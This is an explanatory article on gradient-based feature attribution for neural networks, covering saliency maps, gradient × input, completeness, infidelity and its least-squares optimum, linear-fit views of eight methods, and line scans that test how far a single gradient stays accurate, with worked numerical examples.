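# How faithfully gradient attributions explain a neural network's response to large input changes

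## Gradient attributions and what they say about a changed input

A gradient attribution is a list of scores, one for each input feature of a neural network, showing how steeply the network's output rises or falls as that feature changes. People use these scores to explain single predictions, for instance which pixels led a classifier to label a photograph "dog". The slope describes a very small change to the input exactly, but people usually want to understand large changes, such as deleting a word, covering an object in a picture, or swapping a piece of the network's internal state for another. The slope may vary over a change that large, and then the scores can mislead.

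### Networks, slopes and saliency maps

A neural network can be treated as a function f that takes a list of numbers x₁, x₂, …, called features, and returns a score. The features are pixel values for an image, and for text they represent tokens, which are words and word fragments. The network computes its score in layers, and the intermediate numbers are called activations. Many networks apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit) between layers, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A classifier produces one score per class, and a final softmax step turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

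The gradient of f at an input is the list of slopes ∂f/∂xᵢ, each giving the rate at which the score changes when only feature i changes slightly. A single backward pass through the network computes all the slopes, which explains much of the method's popularity. By contrast, methods that alter the features one by one need at least as many runs of the network as there are features (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*).

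Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned the gradient into a picture. They took the slopes of a class's raw score with respect to the pixels, dropped the signs, kept the largest value among the colour channels at each pixel, and displayed the result as a picture of its own, the saliency map. Their justification starts from a linear scorer, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image x₀ it behaves almost as if it were:

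f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ) · (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ), with the slopes taken at x₀.

The right-hand side is the linearisation of the network at x₀. It turns an attribution into a prediction, because the expected change in the score is the sum of each slope multiplied by the change in its feature. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) defines explanations in general as rules that predict how a black box responds to certain inputs. Under this definition, anyone can check a heat map by comparing the changes in score it predicts with those the network produces.

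### Deleting a feature

The direct way to learn what a feature does is to remove it and run the network again. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did this by covering parts of an image and recording how the classifier's output changed, a method now called occlusion. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use a version of occlusion as a benchmark, in which a feature's score is the output for the full input minus the output with that one feature set to zero. Zero is the baseline, the value that stands for the feature being absent. Researchers can choose other baselines, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list several in common use, including the average input and a blurred copy of the image.

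Gradient × input estimates how much the output would fall if a feature xᵢ were set to zero, without running the network again. Setting xᵢ to zero changes it by −xᵢ, so the linearisation predicts that the output will fall by xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. Fong and Vedaldi derive the same product by multiplying each pixel by a mask value, 1 to keep it and 0 to delete it, and taking the slope of the output with respect to the mask while all its values are 1. Gradient × input is therefore the rate at which the output falls as deletion begins.

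For a linear function the estimate is perfect. Take

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5x₃ + 1

at the input (3, 1, 8), where the output is 8. The gradient is (2, −3, 0.5) and gradient × input is (6, −3, 4). Subtracting the scores of the deleted features from 8 gives the right output for every possible deletion:

| Features set to zero | Predicted output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 8 − 6 = 2 | 2 |
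| x₂ | 8 + 3 = 11 | 11 |
| x₃ | 8 − 4 = 4 | 4 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 8 − 6 + 3 = 5 | 5 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 8 − 6 − 4 = −2 | −2 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 8 + 3 − 4 = 7 | 7 |
| all three | 8 − 6 + 3 − 4 = 1 | 1 |

The three scores add up to 7, the difference between the network's output at the input and its output at the all-zero baseline. Researchers call this property completeness.

A single ReLU can make gradient × input mispredict the effect of deleting a feature. Let g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at the input (3, 1). The output is 2, the gradient is (1, −1), and gradient × input is (3, −1). The score for x₁ predicts that deleting it will lower the output to −1, but the ReLU stops it at 0. The scores are still complete, meaning that they add up to the difference between the output and its value at the zero baseline, which is 2. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) prove in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network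 Visualization* that this holds for every ReLU network without bias terms, so Sarpong and Commey slightly overstate the restriction when they write that gradient × input is complete only for linear functions. Completeness is a weaker property than predicting each deletion correctly. A single score per feature can't record how features interact, and Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient × input, occlusion and three related methods predict the effect of deleting every possible set of features only when the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task in question.

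*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) considers attribution rules that are complete, give zero to features the function ignores, and attribute a sum of functions by adding the attributions for each function. Any such rule equals the gradient times the change from the baseline, plus a remainder. Under a continuity condition, and with features between 0 and 1, the function's largest curvature (the rate at which its slopes change) limits the size of the remainder, which is zero for a linear function.

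### Sensitivity and contribution

In the linear example, x₂ has the largest slope and x₃ the smallest, while gradient × input ranks x₁ first and x₂ last. Both rankings are correct, because they rank different quantities. The slope measures sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when the feature changes slightly. Gradient × input estimates contribution, which is the share of the output that the feature accounts for relative to a baseline.

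Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between sensitivity and contribution with a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05 times the sum in one investment plus 10 times the sum in another. The next dollar should go into the second investment, which has the larger slope. But if the investor holds $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the final capital and the second only $10,000. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) notes that the units differ too, since sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input and contribution in units of output. That paper uses the function sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) as an example. At x₁ = π/2 the sine is at its peak, so its slope is zero, although the term adds 1 to the output compared with x₁ = 0. Gradient × input has the units of a contribution,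 but it also gives zero here because it multiplies the input by a zero slope.

In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) study a network that almost perfectly forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations that meteorologists use as a standard model of chaos. Signed sensitivity scores were almost uncorrelated with the scores of gradient × input and its close relatives, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.02. For magnitudes alone, the correlation rose to at most 0.35. The system's geometry partly explains this. Its states trace two lobes, and near the point where the lobes meet, a small change determines which one the system enters next. Slopes are steepest there, but two of the three variables are close to zero, so gradient × input assigns them very low scores.

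Saliency maps are nevertheless read as showing both sensitivity and contribution, starting with the paper that introduced them. Simonyan and colleagues first describe the map as marking the pixels that need the least change to affect the score the most, which is sensitivity. They then say they expect those pixels to coincide with the object in the image, which is much closer to contribution. When they used the maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet competition, they got 46.4% of the test images wrong, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had been trained to locate objects. This result is decent evidence that large gradients tend to cluster on objects, but it doesn't show how the score would change if the object were removed.

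Fong and Vedaldi object that the gradient fails as a measure of each feature's contribution even for a linear classifier. There the gradient is the list of weights, which is the same for every image, so it cannot show what is salient in a particular one. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that, in general, no map can both measure sensitivity and fully account for the output. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many regions, and a pure sensitivity map must stay the same throughout a region. Reconstructing the output from D features requires D weights and a constant, but a map with D entries cannot hold D + 1 independent numbers.

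### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution map can also convince people without accurately describing the network. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) from faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning). The paper's worst case is a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation of that prediction.

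Jacovi and Goldberg hold that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was right would already understand the model. Better performance by users doesn't show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions even though the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the model works. By the same reasoning, the ImageNet result is mostly evidence of plausibility, because it compares the maps with boxes that people drew.

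The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* describes a classifier that labels a photograph of a dog beside a book "greyhound", with a probability of 35%. The plain gradient highlights the dog and some areas around the book. Grad-CAM, which combines the activations of a late layer using their gradients, highlights only the book. Looking at the two maps does not show whether the network relied on the dog or the book. Most people would trust the map that includes the dog, but the network may have relied on the book.

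Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, and argue for grading faithfulness by degree instead of classifying explanations as faithful or unfaithful. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers rely on proxies whose conclusions vary between tasks and models. Fong and Vedaldi propose measuring faithfulness as prediction error. This is narrower than agreement with the network's reasoning process, since an explanation could correctly predict the effect of a deletion and reveal little about how the network arrived at its output. But prediction error is a matter of degree, and anyone with access to the network can measure it once they specify the input change.

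### Who relies on these readings

People who debug image classifiers look for shortcuts. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes one classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the picture and another that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Attribution maps can expose such shortcuts, which test accuracy often fails to reveal because the test images contain the same tags and snow.

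*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, tests this by planting a shortcut in the training set: a small white square in the corner of every automobile image and no cat image. On test images with the square, the peak of the saliency map fell on it 96% of the time. On images without the square, the peak still fell on that corner 56% of the time, compared with 92% for Grad-CAM. The textbook concludes that Grad-CAM is the more robust detector. That is fair if the purpose is to find places where the network is sensitive, but it is less clear that a map of contributions should highlight an empty corner at all.

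In finance and other regulated fields, auditors, supervisors and the people affected by a decision read these attributions. FSI's *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper on AI explainability for financial regulators, ties explainability to accountability and legal compliance. According to *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods for tabular data, people use attributions to contest adverse decisions and to audit fairness, and a plausible but inaccurate attribution can do them specific harm. A question like "would the bank have approved the loan at a higher income?" concerns a large change. Attributions cannot answer some questions. Bank Underground's *Explainability in machine learning* (2026) cites the Apple Card episode of 2019, in which women appeared to receive lower credit limits than men with similar profiles. Gender was not an input, so a list of input scores would have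 no entry for it.

Researchers apply the same mathematics to activations inside language models. To find the components behind a behaviour, they replace one activation with its value from a different input and measure the effect on the output. This is called activation patching. Repeating it for every component is slow, so many researchers use attribution patching, which estimates the effects from a gradient even though the replacement value may be far from the original.

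### Three responses to a large change

Using a single gradient and accepting the error takes the least computation. This works when the slope stays roughly constant over the whole change. It fails badly under saturation, where the output has gone flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) shows that the slope there is near zero even for a feature that has changed the output.

Another approach is to re-linearise, which means computing gradients at points between the original input and the changed one and combining them. Integrated Gradients, the best-known example, averages the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input. The user has to choose the changed input before computing these gradients.

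Someone who does not yet know which change to make can apply part of a change, recompute the gradient, and use it to choose the next part. Fong and Vedaldi use this method to search for the smallest region whose removal sharply lowers a class score. Their standard setting takes 300 steps per image.

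## Stating the change and the prediction to be checked

In the earlier loan example, the question was whether the bank would have approved the loan at a higher income. Before anyone can check whether an attribution gives the correct answer, they have to choose which of the network's outputs it should predict, which changes to the input it should cover, and how exact the predictions need to be.

### Which output

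Gradient methods work on either a class's logit, which is its raw score before the softmax step, or its probability, as Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Explainability*. Sarpong and Commey define attributions for the logit. The choice matters because softmax flattens out as a probability approaches 1.

Suppose a network that chooses between "dog" and "cat" gives them logits of 8 and 2. The probability of "dog" depends only on the difference, 6, and equals 1/(1 + e⁻⁶), or 99.8%. Suppose also that the logits are linear in the input features, and that two features each contribute 3 to the difference. Deleting one of them lowers the probability to 95.3%, and deleting both lowers it to 50%. Gradient × input predicts the fall in the logit difference exactly. For the probability, it predicts that deleting both features will cause a fall of 1.5 percentage points, but the actual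 fall is almost 50. Because the logits are linear, the whole error comes from the softmax.

A single logit can also mislead because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. If a deletion lowers the "dog" logit by 1 and the "cat" logit by 3, "dog" becomes more likely relative to "cat" even though its own logit has fallen. The logit difference is therefore better for explaining why the network preferred one class to another. Someone who needs a probability can predict the logit difference and then apply the softmax, though with more than two classes this requires a prediction for every logit.

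### Which changes

A complete description of a change gives the new value of every feature that changes. "Deleting income" is incomplete because the income field must still contain a value.

Finding the effect of one such change doesn't require an attribution, because running the network on the changed input gives the new output exactly. If the applicant wants to know about an income of $60,000, the bank can enter that figure and read off the answer, whereas a gradient would give only an estimate. The same applies to any list of changes short enough to run.

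Repeated runs can also answer questions about a range of values, if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider an X-ray classifier that may rely on a watermark ten pixels in size. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether changing those pixels by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. The test would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. By their formula, a single pixel needs only five runs, but the number grows exponentially with the number of features that change together.

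Attributions become useful when there are too many candidate changes to test each one by running the network. A 20-word sentence, for example, has about a million (2^20) possible sets of words to delete. A single backward pass gives a score for each word, and the sum of the scores in a set predicts the effect of deleting those words. The user can then run the network on the most promising sets to measure the actual effect.

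Another use is dividing a joint effect among features. In the earlier example g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at the input (3, 1), deleting x₁ lowers the output by 2, and deleting x₂ raises it by 1. These effects add up to a fall of 1, but deleting both features lowers the output by 2. Forward passes give all three numbers, but deciding how much of the additional fall to assign to each feature requires a rule, which varies between attribution methods.

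In many applications the user has a distribution of changes in mind, such as "a random part of the picture is covered". The details of the distribution matter too. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) argue that deleting scattered pixels from a photograph removes very little information because the neighbouring pixels are still there, so they delete square patches instead.

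### Size, sign or ranking

A bank forecasting a new credit score needs the size of the effect. An applicant deciding whether to raise or lower a credit balance needs only its sign, and an engineer choosing which ten deletions to run needs only a good ranking. Halving every attribution score would make the bank's forecast inaccurate, but it wouldn't affect the applicant or the engineer because the signs and the ranking would stay the same.

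The sign of a score is easier to get right than its size, but whether it is right still depends on which change the user has in mind. Bilodeau and colleagues study functions such as f(x) = ax² − x at x = 1. Suppose the baseline is a distribution of values with a mean of 0 and a mean square of ½. Completeness requires the feature's score to equal f(1) minus the average output over the baseline, which is a/2 − 1. The slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1, so for any a between ½ and 2, the score is negative even though a small increase in x would raise the output. If a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, this happens 29% of the time.

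Both numbers are correct, since the score measures contribution and the slope measures sensitivity. Bilodeau and colleagues found that the signs disagree between a quarter and half of the time for this family of functions, but the rate depends heavily on the baseline. With a single baseline value of 0.8, the signs disagree only when a is between 0.50 and 0.56, or about 2% of the time.

### Infidelity

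Yeh and colleagues turn these choices into a number. Let I be the amount subtracted from the input, so that the changed input is x − I, and let φ be a list of scores per unit of change, like the gradient. The predicted fall in the output is I·φ, each feature's change times its score, added up. The infidelity of φ is

E[(I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²],

where E stands for the average over the chosen distribution of changes. It is the mean squared error of the predictions, and it is zero when φ predicts every change perfectly. Earlier work by Ancona and colleagues had used the correlation between predicted and actual falls, which stays the same if someone halves all the scores. Infidelity does not, so it suits users who care about size.

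For the function g at (3, 1), suppose the changes of interest are deleting x₁, deleting x₂ and deleting both, all equally likely. The table compares the gradient with the scores that have the lowest possible infidelity for these changes:

| Features set to zero | I | Actual fall | Predicted by the gradient, (1, −1) | Predicted by the best scores, (7/9, −2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (3, 0) | 2 | 3 | 2⅓ |
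| x₂ | (0, 1) | −1 | −1 | −⅔ |
| both | (3, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1⅔ |
| Infidelity | | | 1/3 | 1/9 |

No pair of scores can achieve zero error, because the predictions for the two single deletions always add up to the prediction for the double deletion, and the actual falls in the output do not add up this way. The gradient predicts two of the three changes exactly and is wrong by 1 on the other. The best scores are wrong by ⅓ on all three, but their total squared error is lower because squaring penalises one large error more than several small ones. The gradient is still more accurate for someone who only deletes x₂.

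### The attribution with the least infidelity

Yeh and colleagues give a formula for the best scores:

φ* = (E[I Iᵀ])⁻¹ · E[I Iᵀ G(I)].

Here I is a column of numbers, Iᵀ is the same numbers as a row, and G(I) is the average gradient between x − I and x, as in Integrated Gradients. Multiplying it by the change gives exactly the fall in the output:

Iᵀ G(I) = f(x) − f(x − I).

The right-hand factor is therefore the average of I times the fall. Its entry for a feature is large if big changes in that feature tend to coincide with big falls in the output. The entry alone would be a poor score, since a feature could get a large one by having large changes or by usually changing together with a more influential feature.

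The left-hand factor corrects the scores for both effects. It is the inverse of E[I Iᵀ], a square matrix with one row and one column per feature. The diagonal entries of E[I Iᵀ] are each feature's mean squared change, and the other entries measure how much pairs of features change together.

The formula comes from setting the slope of the infidelity with respect to φ to zero, which gives E[I(Iᵀφ − fall)] = 0, and solving for φ. For the three deletions of g, E[I Iᵀ] has the rows (6, 1) and (1, ⅔), and the average of I times the fall is (4, ⅓). Solving the two equations gives φ = (7/9, −2/3), as in the table.

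This is ordinary least-squares regression with no intercept and with the falls in output as the data. Yeh and colleagues describe it as a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, similar to SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. But the formula uses gradients only to calculate the fall in output, which two forward passes can measure, so the best attribution for a distribution of changes can be computed without gradients. This does take many runs of the network, and Yeh and colleagues sampled 20,000 changes.

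The formula breaks down if there is only one possible change. Suppose that I is always (3, 1), meaning that both features are deleted. Then I Iᵀ has the rows (9, 3) and (3, 1). The first row is three times the second, so the table has no inverse. The infidelity is zero whenever

3φ₁ + φ₂ = 2,

and infinitely many pairs of scores satisfy this. Multiplying each score by its feature's change turns them into contributions, such as (3, −1), (2, 0) or (0, 2). The contributions always add up to 2, so completeness is the same as zero infidelity for a single change, the move from the input to the baseline. It gives the total effect of that move, which a forward pass would have given anyway, and leaves open how to divide it.

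The choice of changes alone can produce several familiar attributions. Yeh and colleagues prove that very small changes to single features lead to the gradient, and that deleting one feature at a time leads to occlusion. A particular weighting of all possible deletions leads to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. For g at (3, 1), the contributions are:

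| Changes used for the fit | x₁ | x₂ | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small changes to single features | 3 | −1 | Gradient × input |
| Deleting each feature alone | 2 | −1 | Occlusion |
| Deleting x₁, x₂ or both, equally likely | 2⅓ | −⅔ | Least infidelity |
| Deleting both, matched exactly, and each alone as closely as possible | 2½ | −½ | Shapley value |
| Deleting both and nothing else | Any two numbers that add up to 2 | | Any complete method |

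Yeh and colleagues also measured how much the choice matters for real networks. They covered random square patches in 50 images from each dataset and gave every attribution its best overall scale before computing its infidelity. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the infidelity was 2.38 for gradient × input, 1.88 for Integrated Gradients and 0.46 for the attribution fitted to square patches. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the figures were 15.99, 16.03 and 2.27 in the same order. The fitted attribution was bound to do well because it minimises infidelity, but the size of the gap shows how much worse the standard methods are than the best possible list of scores for these changes.

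Yeh and colleagues found similar evidence in a small study with people. They trained two networks on pictures with an animal in one half and a caption in the other, so that one network relied on the animal and the other on the caption. Sixteen people tried to tell from attributions which half a network was using. They were right 47% of the time with the gradient, which is about chance, and 88% of the time with an attribution fitted to the effect of deleting whole halves. The fitted attribution had an advantage because it matched the question people were asked. But that question could be answered without a heat map, by deleting each half in turn and running the network twice.

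### Eight methods as linear fits

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. They show that eight popular explanation methods fit a linear function to the network around the input. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood, meaning the distribution of changed inputs used for the fit, and in the loss, which measures how badly the linear function fits.

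Some of the methods use the squared difference between the network's output and the linear function's output. The others compare slopes. A linear function's slopes are its weights w, so matching slopes means choosing w to minimise the average of ‖∇f − w‖² over the neighbourhood, where ∇f is the network's gradient. The solution is the average gradient, so all the gradient methods in the list average gradients over different sets of points.

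| Method | Neighbourhood | What the fit compares |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Random noise added to the input, shrinking to nothing | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Random noise added to the input | Slopes |
| C-LIME | Random noise added to the input | Outputs |
| Gradient × input | All features multiplied by one factor just below 1 | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | All features multiplied by one factor between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
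| Occlusion | One feature deleted at a time | Falls in output |
| LIME | Random sets of features deleted, with more weight on inputs close to the original | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Random sets of features deleted, with the weights that yield Shapley values | Outputs |

For gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, the fit uses slopes with respect to the factor that multiplies each feature, so the chain rule multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. Han and colleagues exclude Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT, among others, from this account.

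Viewing attributions as fits also explains why they disagree so often. Two methods with different neighbourhoods approximate the network on different inputs, and each may be accurate on its own inputs. An extreme case is f(x) = sin(πx) at x = 1. Deleting x changes nothing, because the sine is zero at both 0 and 1, so occlusion gives a score of zero, while the gradient is −π. Han and colleagues use similar functions to argue that methods based on deletion are unreliable for continuous data. Zero is the right answer for someone who will only ever delete the feature, but the objection is fair if the user wants to know about values between 0 and 1.

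*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) presents a more recent method that lets the user set the neighbourhood directly, through a parameter σ. Inputs are lists of yes-or-no features, coded +1 and −1, and each feature flips independently with probability 1/(1 + e^σ). At σ = 0 every combination is equally likely. When σ is positive, an input is less likely the more features it changes, and at σ = 2 about 12% of the features flip on average. The method then looks for the linear function with the smallest squared error among those that use at most k features and match the network's output exactly at the original input.

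The last condition separates this method from LIME. Koriche and colleagues report that LIME's linear functions regularly don't match the network's output at the input they explain, and that not having to match it sometimes gives LIME a smaller average error. Infidelity doesn't have this mismatch because it compares changes in output, and an input change of zero always gets a predicted output change of zero.

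### No explanation fits everywhere

If each attribution is treated as a fit to the network over some neighbourhood, the no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues shows that no single attribution can fit every neighbourhood unless the network is itself as simple as its explanation.

To prove this, suppose the possible explanations are, for example, all linear functions. Each one has a worst error, which is the most it misses the network's output by at any input in the domain. Let d be the smallest of these worst errors. Now take a linear function g* that fits well in a neighbourhood of x₀. Its worst error over the domain is at least d, because d is the smallest worst error of any linear function. The points on the straight line from x₀ to the input where g* is most wrong form a new neighbourhood. This neighbourhood contains that input, so the worst error of g* in it is also at least d.

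The function f(x) = x² on the range from 0 to 1 is an example. The best straight line, x − ⅛, has a maximum error of ⅛, so d = ⅛. The tangent at x = ½ is x − ¼, and its error is at most 0.01 when x changes by at most 0.1. At the ends of the range its error is ¼, so it fails on a neighbourhood that reaches them, as the theorem implies. For a linear network, d is zero and the theorem rules nothing out.

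The theorem guarantees that a bad neighbourhood exists, but not that it contains the changes the user cares about, because the proof uses the worst input in the whole domain. Someone who changes x by at most 0.1 can use the tangent despite the theorem. The guarantee also concerns only the largest error on the line, so the average error, which infidelity measures, could still be small.

The choice of neighbourhood matters in practice. Han and colleagues trained a small network to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country, then changed the features that each attribution method ranked as least important. When they set these features to zero, the output changed least for gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and the deletion methods. When they added random noise instead, the output changed least for the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. In both cases, the methods that did best were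 those that use the same kind of change as the test.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that some attributions can fail in the region that interests the user. Their result covers methods that are complete and that treat a sum of single-feature functions one feature at a time, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the Shapley-based family that includes KernelSHAP. For a function f of one feature, completeness makes the score equal to f(x) minus the output at the baseline. The behaviour of f near x doesn't constrain its value at a distant baseline, so a function that rises at x and one that falls at x can have the same score. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any score is compatible with any behaviour near x, as long as the baseline lies outside that region and the class of possible networks is fairly rich.

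This is a worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks on eight datasets by moving one feature up or down by as much as 10% of its range. In nearly all tests, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output. The plain gradient was clearly better on some tabular datasets, but no better than guessing on images.

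The gradient also needs assumptions about the network to be informative. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down the functions the network could be computing to a set that is less able to fit random labels. If the user knows only that the function is differentiable and has outputs between −1 and 1, the gradient is not informative. Any such function can be bent sharply in a tiny region around x to match the explanation's gradient there, while its values stay almost the same everywhere else.

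A limit on the size of the gradient does not rule this out. Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient becomes informative if there is also a limit on how fast it changes. Alternatively, whoever supplies the explanation can state a radius around the input and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within it. But any drop in the remaining functions' ability to fit random labels counts as "informative", so the prediction for a particular deletion may still be inaccurate.

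### Matching the method to the change

The best rule is to fit the attribution to the kind of change the user wants to predict, and to skip it if the user can run the network on the changed input.

| What the user wants to know | What to compute |
|---|---|
| The effect of one change, or of a list short enough to run | The network's output on each changed input |
| The effects of many very small changes | The gradient |
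| The effect of deleting each feature alone | Occlusion, or gradient × input if there are too many features, followed by forward passes for the top candidates |
| The effects of changing many different groups of features | The scores with the least infidelity for a sample of those groups |
| How to divide the effect of one large change | A complete attribution between the two inputs, such as Integrated Gradients |
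| Which change would produce a desired output | A step-by-step search that recomputes the attribution |

Anyone who fits scores to a sample of changes should measure the infidelity on different changes from the same distribution. A linear function with one score per feature can match a small sample very closely and still predict new changes badly. Han and colleagues recommend splitting the sample into training, validation and test sets, as in ordinary machine learning, and know of no implementation of LIME that does this.

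## Finding how far one gradient can be trusted

A gradient is exact for very small changes, but how small they must be depends on the network, the input and the direction of the change. Running the network on inputs that move in steps from the original to the changed version shows where the output departs from the straight line the gradient predicts. If it does so too early, the remedy depends on the cause. Smoothing the gradient helps with noise but does little if the output has gone flat.

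### Scanning the line to the changed input

Let Δ be the list of changes to the features, so that the changed input is x + Δ. For a line scan, the user runs the network at x + tΔ for a series of values of t, from 0 (the original input) to 1 (the full change), and compares each output with the tangent,

f(x) + t · (∇f(x)·Δ),

where ∇f(x)·Δ is the gradient's prediction for the full change. The gradient's range ends at the first t where the gap exceeds whatever error the user can accept.

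*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output equals x when x is below 1 and stays at 1 above that. Deleting the feature at x = 2 changes x from 2 to 0, so Δ = −2.

| t | x + tΔ | Output | Tangent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

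The slope at x = 2 is zero, so the gradient predicts no change, but the output falls by 1. The tangent is exact until t = 0.5, halfway through the move, and fails from there. In the opposite direction, from 0 to 2, the initial slope is 1, so the tangent predicts a rise of 2, twice the actual rise. It again fails from t = 0.5.

The range can also differ between changes to the same input. For the earlier example g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (3, 1), the tangent is exact throughout the change when the user deletes x₂ or both features. When the user deletes only x₁, the tangent is exact until t = 2/3, where the ReLU reaches zero.

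One run is enough to find the effect of a single change, so scans are more useful on a sample of changes. With 20 steps per scan, testing 50 sets of words from a 20-word sentence takes 1,000 runs, and the results indicate how well the gradient would do on the million or so other sets. The sample should resemble the changes the user will act on. A user who plans to choose the sets with the largest predicted effects should scan some of those too, because the largest predictions tend to be overestimates.

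A range measured on one input may not apply to another. Rosenzweig, Cvetković and Rosenzweig (2021), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with Nonlinear Saliency Maps*, found that the gradient at the original image was enough to guide a long series of edits for some images but not for others.

### Saturation

In the table above, the output is flat at first because the ReLU has switched off. Redundant evidence can also make the output flat at first. Let f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) at the input (2, 2), where either feature alone is enough for the full score of 1. Both slopes are zero, which is correct for each single deletion because the output stays at 1. But deleting both features lowers the output to 0, and the scan for this double deletion is flat until t = 0.75. Testing the gradient only on single deletions would miss this error.

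Softmax adds saturation of its own. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, derive the gradient of a class's probability pᵢ from the gradients of the logits zⱼ:

∇pᵢ = pᵢ · (∇zᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ).

With two classes, the gradient of the probability equals p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit difference. In the earlier example, where "dog" had a probability of 99.8%, the factor p(1 − p) is about 0.0025, compared with 0.25 when the two classes are equally likely, so the same logit gradient produces a probability gradient a hundred times smaller. Using the gradient of the logit difference removes this cause of small gradients, but not the saturation inside the network.

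Saturation is hard to notice without a large change to the input. At x = 2 in the first example, the slope is also zero at every nearby input, so a user who checks the gradient by recomputing it at those inputs will get zero each time.

### Crossing linear regions

Each linear region of a ReLU network ends where one of its ReLUs switches on or off. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, give the distance from an input to the nearest switch as the smallest value, over all neurons, of

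|z(x)| / ‖∇z(x)‖,

where z is the number entering the neuron's ReLU and ‖∇z‖ is the length of its gradient with respect to the input. For g at (3, 1), z is 2 and its gradient, (1, −1), has length √2, so the distance is √2, or about 1.41. The tangent is exact for every change shorter than that.

In trained networks, the distance to the nearest boundary is much smaller. Hanin and Rolnick trained small networks on MNIST, with test accuracies of 95 to 98%, and measured this distance at 10,000 points. The average distance multiplied by the number of neurons stayed between about 0.4 and 1.5. A network with three layers of 64 neurons would have a typical distance of 0.002 to 0.008. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one white pixel black is a change of length 1, more than a hundred times as far. A change is rarely in the direction of the nearest boundary, so it usually goes further than this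 distance before crossing one. Still, an infinite line through a training image and the all-zero image passed through about as many linear regions as the network had neurons.

Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, counted the switches between pairs of real inputs, which is closer to the changes people ask about. They used a medical dataset with 30 measurements of cell nuclei per case and a network with two layers of 64 neurons. They located every switch exactly by solving linear equations layer by layer, whereas a scan can miss a short kink. Before training, there were about 46 switches on the line between two malignant cases and 71 between a malignant and a benign case. Training lowered the first count by 24%, to roughly 35, and raised the second by 19%, to roughly 84. Almost every switch produced a kink in the output,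 so at least on this dataset, training added kinks along changes from one diagnosis to the other.

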